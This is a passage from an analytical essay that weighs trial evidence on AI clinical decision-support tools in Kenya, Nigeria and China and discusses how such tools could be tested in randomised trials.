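The tool reduces failures in each clinic but appears to increase them overall, because most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failure is more common. Agweyu and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between clinics and between officers, so it is a better guide than the raw totals. But it was based on only 196 failures, fewer than two per officer, and a result that changes direction after adjustment deserves some caution. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would probably have reduced the imbalance.

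NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw count of failures was higher with the tool. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, ranging from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

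The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall to 1.5% would take about 32,000 patients, assuming the same design effect of 1.5. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Clinical officers often did not take the advice. The panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with red alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. The panel judged the officers' decision on whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6% of cases. This means $f$ in the formula was low, which would have diluted any benefit from good advice.

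The antibiotic result comes closest to testing a prescribing habit in this trial. Among the patients with fever in this analysis, 76% received antibiotics when the officer had the tool and 79% when the officer did not. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the practice may be too ingrained to change easily, or that the group was too small to show a change. Across the whole trial, spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run, but officers may simply have chosen cheaper drugs.

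### Rated quality and recovery

Penda had already tested the tool in a larger study, which Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the researchers analysed 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a one-month introductory period, clinicians with the tool made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

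The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 4.3% of those whose clinician didn't have the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of those whose clinician did. That difference could be due to chance, and only about 38% of patients answered. Most people with a cough or a sore throat recover whatever treatment they are given, so even a real reduction in errors may barely change how many feel better after a week. Some errors, such as untreated anaemia, could still matter later.

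The physicians' ratings were fairly unreliable. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.223). Korom and colleagues also had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the notes. With the tool, there were 21.5% fewer treatment errors by GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% fewer by o3's, so an evaluator who relied on automated ratings would have reported a considerably larger benefit than one who relied on physicians' ratings.

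Korom and colleagues also ran the tool silently for clinicians who did not have access, so they could analyse visits that triggered a red alert separately. Treatment errors fell by 18.0% in these visits, compared with 12.7% in all visits. This fits the dilution argument, but the red-alert visits in the two groups were not quite comparable. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool had learned to avoid some alerts, and the share of their visits that started with one had fallen from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. Their visits that still triggered alerts may therefore have involved harder cases or less careful clinicians.

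How much clinicians used the tool also mattered. In the introductory month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then coached clinicians and told each one how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved alert dropped from 35–40% to 20%. The later trial added no such incentives, so its clinicians may have had less encouragement to use the tool. But clinicians under pressure to clear alerts can sometimes do so by adding a line to the record. Errors in history-taking, which depend heavily on what the clinician writes down, fell by 32%, far more than treatment errors did.

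*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether better notes mean better decisions. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a plan for each, which they revised after reading feedback from a language model. A physician separately examined and treated each patient, then rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

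The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Three academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The academics had only the written record, so they could not see what the health workers had missed. The feedback led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add urine infection and anaemia tests that were negative.

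The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient. Its advice on tests and prescriptions was about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This weakens the common assurance that a human will filter out bad advice, at least when the human has less training than a doctor. However, the physician's plan is only another clinician's judgement, and no patient received treatment based on the model's advice, so the study cannot show whether the advice would have helped patients recover.

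All three studies used general language models not trained on the clinics' past prescriptions, and Penda had fitted its tool to Kenyan guidelines. The studies are evidence that rated quality can improve without a measurable improvement in health, which applies to any recommender. However, they do not directly test a recommender that has learned local doctors' habits. Such a system would probably depart from usual care less often, so its effect on outcomes would be even harder to measure.

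### Trials in stroke and sepsis

A large Chinese trial did find better outcomes. GOLDEN BRIDGE II randomised 77 hospitals, 38 to use a system for patients with strokes caused by a blocked artery and 39 to continue usual care. The system analyses brain scans to classify the cause of the stroke and recommends evidence-based treatment. BMJ Group's *Offers a more efficient and scalable method for improving stroke care* gives these results for 21,603 patients admitted between 2021 and 2023:

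| Outcome | With the system | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New stroke, heart attack or related death, 3 months | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| The same, 12 months | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Score for quality of stroke care | 91.4% | 89.8% |

Over a year, the group assigned to the system had about 15 fewer events per 1,000 patients. Disability, deaths from all causes and bleeding did not differ significantly between the groups.

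The trial is much stronger evidence of benefit than a panel's approval, but it does not isolate the effect of the recommendations. *GOLDEN BRIDGE II*, the American Heart Association's summary of the trial, describes a multifaceted intervention, and staff knew which group they were in. Doctors at the hospitals with the system also received training. NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* describes a care score that combined 13 measures. The score rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which seems a small change to produce a 26% reduction in events at three months. The system may have improved care in ways the score did not capture, or the hospitals may have differed in other respects, such as care after discharge.

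GOLDEN BRIDGE II shows that a trial can detect a benefit when events are common enough. At 12 months, its event rate with usual care was almost three times the failure rate in the Kenyan trial, and it had more than twice as many patients. But the system it tested, like AI Consult, gives advice based on published evidence, so its success does not show that copying clinicians would work.

No randomised trial of software that learns sepsis treatment from hospital records appears to have reported results. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review of the vasopressin study, points out that reinforcement learning can try out its decisions in real or simulated worlds outside medicine, while in medicine researchers train and evaluate it on historical data. Zhang, Liang and colleagues took the same approach to steroid doses in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement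 learning* (August 2026), training on one database and testing on another.

### Objections to running trials

The most obvious objection to a trial is its cost, since it has to recruit patients, follow them up and pay experts to review what happened. Hospitals that plan to introduce a recommender anyway can reduce the expense by doing so in a random order. For example, two of eight hospitals could start every three months, with those still waiting as the comparison. The analysis must allow for changes over time, because later months contain more patients treated with the software. Penda's 2025 rollout shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach, because it included almost 40,000 visits in 11 weeks but the routine phone calls did not reach most of the patients.

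Developers also object that models change faster than trials can produce results. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and its results came out in the summer of 2026. Better models than GPT-4o were available by then, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for a particular time. The stroke system has a related problem, according to NeuroNews, because it may need constant updates as guidelines change.

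A platform trial can keep up with changing software by keeping one comparison group running under a permanent protocol and adding or dropping versions as they appear. Testing three versions in separate trials with 1,000 patients per group would take 6,000 patients, while testing them together against a shared comparison group would take 4,000. Researchers should compare each version's patients only with comparison patients who enrolled during the same period, since usual care changes too.

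Not every update needs a new trial. If an updated model gives the same advice as the old one on 98% of a large set of stored cases, the old trial's result probably still applies to most patients. Researchers can then concentrate on the other 2%, which need checking because a small share of dangerous changes could outweigh the benefits elsewhere.

When nobody knows whether a tool helps, giving it to half the clinicians treats neither group of patients unfairly, although some people consider it unethical to withhold a tool that experts rate highly. In the Kenyan results, high ratings did not guarantee better outcomes. Others worry that untested advice may harm people. Kenyan officers kept the final decision, and an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients. Abaluck and colleagues kept the model's advice out of treatment altogether, which protected patients but made it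 impossible to measure effects on their health. Where earlier trials have already shown that one treatment is better, researchers should not randomise patients to advice that favours the worse one, and can correct the software instead.

The hardest objection is that some outcomes are too rare or come too late for a trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in events such as death and hospital admission would take more than 100,000 primary care patients, and they decided not to extend their trial. They also acknowledge that 14 days may be too short to see some benefits. For example, undiagnosed high blood pressure might not cause a stroke for ten years.

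Researchers can start with conditions where serious events are common, or follow patients through national registries for years after the trial ends. They can also measure whether more eligible patients receive treatments that earlier trials have shown to work, and use those trials' results to estimate the benefit, as with guideline concordance. This estimate is possible only for treatments that already have good evidence.
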